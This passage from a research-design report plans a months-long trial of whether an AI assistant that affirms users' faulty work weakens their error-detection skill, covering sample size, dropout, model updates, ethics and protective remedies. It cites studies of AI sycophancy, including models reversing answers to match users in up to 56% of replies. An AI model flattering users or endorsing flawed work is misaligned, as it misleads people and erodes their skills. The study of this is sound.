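n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² = 1,372

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

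Twenty responses from one person are not independent, because a good checker tends to catch most of the errors. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in responses that comes from lasting differences between people. At 0.1, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many responses. With 20 errors per person, that means

1,372 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 199 people

If 15.7% of participants drop out, as in the AI groups of the three-week trial, each group must start with about 236 people, for a total of 944.

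This is probably too few. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the simple calculation | People tested per group | Recruited per group, with 15.7% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 236 |
| Three comparisons instead of one | 266 | 315 |
| Measuring d′ instead of errors caught | About 340 | About 400 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.35 | 525 | 623 |
| A gap of three points (68% and 65%) | 563 | 667 |
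| Detecting recovery of half the loss by week 8 | 796 | 944 |

Measuring d′ takes more people because false alarms vary by chance too. The figure in the table assumes that participants object to 15% of the sound passages.

An intraclass correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people took an unassisted fractions test, and the spread of their scores implies a correlation of roughly 0.35. Professional checkers may differ less in checking skill than the general public does in fractions. The baseline test can also remove much of this extra variation, because it shows who was good at checking from the start.

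The three-point gap matters because it is the affirmation effect in the earlier example. A trial large enough to detect the combined effect of affirmation and assistance can easily be too small to detect either effect separately.

The simple calculation also compares the groups only once, but the trial measures change. Each person's change is the difference between two noisy scores, so comparing changes takes 2(1 − r) times as many people, where r is the correlation between scores on the two tests. If r is 0.3, the trial needs 40% more people. Showing recovery can take even more. If a five-point gap shrinks to 2.5 points by week 8, the change is half the size of the original gap, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting that gap when r is 0.5.

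Adding participants can't make up for testing too few errors. If affirmation has a large effect on some kinds of error and none on others, the average over 20 errors could be misleading. Suppose the effect varies between errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. This variation alone leaves a typical uncertainty in the average effect of 2.2 points with 20 errors, and 0.7 points with the 180 errors on nine rotated forms.

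Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which requires 392 to 1,568 people per group by the same simple formula. Fan and Trattner both recommend simulating the whole trial, with realistic variation and dropout, before choosing a sample size. A fair guess is 600 to 950 recruits per group, or about 2,400 to 3,800 in total.

The sample size also determines what a null result would mean. Trattner warns that a nonsignificant difference does not show that two groups are equivalent. To show equivalence, the researchers must first choose a range of differences too small to matter, and the whole 90% confidence interval must then fall inside it. With 199 people per group, the interval extends about 2.9 points either side of the estimate, so the estimated loss would have to be smaller than about two points to rule out a loss of five.

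### Practice, outside AI and dropout

Nine tests give people a lot of practice at finding seeded errors. Every group gets the same practice, so it can't create a difference between them, but it could hide one by maintaining the affirming group's skills. To check, researchers could give a random third of each group only the baseline test and the tests at removal and week 8. If affirmation does more harm in that third, the monthly tests were protecting the others. Participants should get no feedback on their answers until the trial ends.

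Keeping one group away from AI for eight months will be difficult. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people stopped using AI assistants for a set period and a browser extension recorded their ChatGPT messages. Of the people in the treatment group who finished, 81% complied fully. If 19% of the no-AI group secretly used AI and performed like the assistant groups, a five-point difference would shrink to about four, and the trial would need 50% more people. Browser records miss AI use on phones and other devices, so researchers should combine them with supervised tests and anonymous questions. Wu and colleagues compared participants' reports of AI use with usage logs, and the same comparison would be a useful check on the three assistant groups.

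Dropout will probably exceed 15.7%, since that figure covers only three weeks. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 37.1% of 1,182 chatbot users completed a second survey about a year later. If 40% of participants leave the proposed trial, it would need 332 recruits per group even by the simple calculation.

Unequal dropout is worse than high dropout because it can produce a difference where none exists. In the deactivation experiment, 85.9% of the treatment group and 74.3% of the control group completed the final survey. Suppose the affirming and neutral groups would both catch 70% of errors if everyone stayed, but 15% of the neutral group leave, and those people would have caught only 50%. The rest of the neutral group then average 73.5%, so affirmation appears to reduce error detection by 3.5 percentage points.

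Researchers can reduce this risk by paying participants most of the money at the end and inviting those who stop using their assistant to take the remaining tests. They should analyse every participant as part of the group to which that person was assigned. Trattner also recommends recalculating the result as if those who left would have done worse than those who stayed.

### Keeping the assistant the same for six months

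Companies update their models often, and an update can change how much a model affirms its users. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, then asked again while stating a preference opposite to that answer. The models reversed their answers to match the user in 5% to 56% of replies, and more capable models generally did so less often. If an update in month three moved the affirming assistant from one end of that range to the other, the second half of the trial would test a different treatment.

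The safest choice is a model with downloadable weights that the researchers run themselves. Maier and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights but accessed it through Amazon's cloud service. They tested their instructions on 55 invented messages until three complete passes produced the intended behaviour, then froze the configuration. A six-month trial could run a similar set of drafts, some faulty and some sound, through each assistant every month and record how many it approves.

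Freezing the model makes outside use more tempting, because participants will have seen newer and better assistants by the end of the trial. It also means the results will describe an older model. If the affirming group does worse, though, the cause probably applies to newer models too, since the groups differ in the verdicts they receive and not in the model's ability.

### The ethics of an affirming group

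The researchers would be telling some people that faulty work is sound, which they suspect could make those people worse at their jobs. But many people already get such praise from ordinary chatbots, and the affirming assistant in this trial flags as many errors as the neutral one. These two facts justify running the trial with safeguards, but not hiding from participants what the researchers are doing.

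Before participants consent, researchers should tell them that their assistant might praise or criticise work regardless of its quality. Telling them could weaken the effect, but probably not by much, since a warning banner did little to reduce the influence of affirming advice about personal conflicts. The trial should exclude work in which a missed error could injure someone or deprive them of a benefit they depend on, and employers should still have a second person review work as usual. An independent committee could examine the results each month and stop the affirming condition if error detection fell by more than an agreed amount.

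The test results could also harm participants if their employers saw them. Fan's safeguards for students would suit employees too: participants can leave without penalty, a research team controls the data, nobody uses the scores for decisions about individuals, and the researchers delete the records after a set time. Trattner adds that researchers should not delay a necessary correction merely to avoid affecting an experiment's results. At the end, participants should learn which errors they missed and get a chance to practise finding such errors.

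### Cheaper designs

The weekly hour and nine 90-minute tests take each participant about 48 hours. At $30 an hour, that comes to about $1.3 million for 944 people and $5.4 million for 3,800, excluding software and staff. Three cheaper designs could answer part of the question.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Whether assistance changes unassisted performance | The comparison group shrinks as more people get the assistant |
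| Random AI-free days | How people perform on days without AI while they still use it | No group without recent exposure |
| Outages | The same, without warning | Rare, and logs seldom record missed errors |

In a staggered rollout, a company gives an assistant to people or teams in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose staggering its removal as well, so that some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This lets researchers estimate what they call the skilling effect, the difference in unassisted performance between people who have just lost the assistant and people who never had it.

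With six monthly periods, their design has 12 different schedules. If researchers divided 944 people equally among them, only about 79 would lose the assistant in any given month. The skilling effect also applies only to the moment of removal, when lost skill and a lingering habit can't be told apart, so the design would still need the later retests.

Random AI-free days need fewer participants, because each person works both with and without the assistant. But Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates of the assistant's benefit when people adapt to the assistant. For example, a loss of unassisted skill would make the assistant look more helpful, as Budzyń and colleagues warned about trials of colonoscopy software. A baseline test would reveal the loss but not its cause. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated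 use.

Assistant outages cost nothing and catch people unprepared, as in the customer-service study. To use them to measure error detection, a company would have to keep seeding errors while the assistant was down.

A staggered rollout is probably the best of the three designs for a company that plans to introduce an assistant anyway, because the teams still waiting for it provide a comparison group at little extra cost. All three designs compare having AI with not having it, so to measure the effect of affirmation, the company would also have to randomise whether its assistant praises people's work.

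### Adding groups that might be protected

If affirmation does weaken error detection, the same trial could test two remedies. The first is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. The analyst would mark the figures she doubts and state how sure she is before the assistant's comments appear, which guarantees her some practice at finding errors herself on every memo.

In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people who had to attempt brain teasers alone before getting AI help did better than people who had help from the start. The AI gave only helpful answers, so the experiment could not show whether a first attempt helps people catch an AI's mistakes. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that people wrote better essays when they worked alone before getting AI access, but only if they had enough time.

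The evidence is mixed on whether forming a judgment first protects people from wrong advice. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer first, or withholding the AI's answer for a while, reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three interventions of this kind failed among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's ultimately agreed with the AI more than physicians who used it throughout. This may have been reasonable, since the AI was often right, but it shows that making a first judgment doesn't guarantee an independent final one.

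The AI in these experiments had its own answer, which could contradict the person's, but an affirming assistant will agree with the analyst. If she records that a wrong growth rate looks right, its agreement may make her surer of her mistake than if she had never committed to a view. The software should therefore hide her judgment from the assistant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by keeping the human and AI judgments independent and combining them afterwards. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The comparison did not test whether people kept their own skills.

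People may also resent the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the interventions that best reduced overreliance the most frustrating or cumbersome. Over six months, participants might type anything to get past the screen, so the trial should record how long they spend on the first judgment and how accurate it is.

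The other remedy is feedback on how people use the assistant. Maier and colleagues gave people ten fraction problems and an assistant that supplied full answers only on request. After each problem, some participants saw how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice, along with a prompt to notice how well they understood the next problem. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). On the unassisted test that followed, participants who had received feedback got about 66% right, compared with 60% for those who had not.

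Both results only just reached significance on one-sided tests, and the confidence interval for the test scores is consistent with no effect. People given feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI, who scored 65%. Offering points for using less help had no detectable benefit. The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether feedback still works after months, when people may have stopped reading it. The analyst's feedback might be that she had asked the assistant to check nine of her last ten memos before reading them through herself.

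Researchers could test either remedy by giving it to a random half of each assistant group. Estimating the remedy's average effect this way would require few extra participants. Testing whether the remedy helps users of the affirming assistant more than users of the neutral one would require about four times as many participants for an effect of the same size, so that comparison may have to wait for a second trial.
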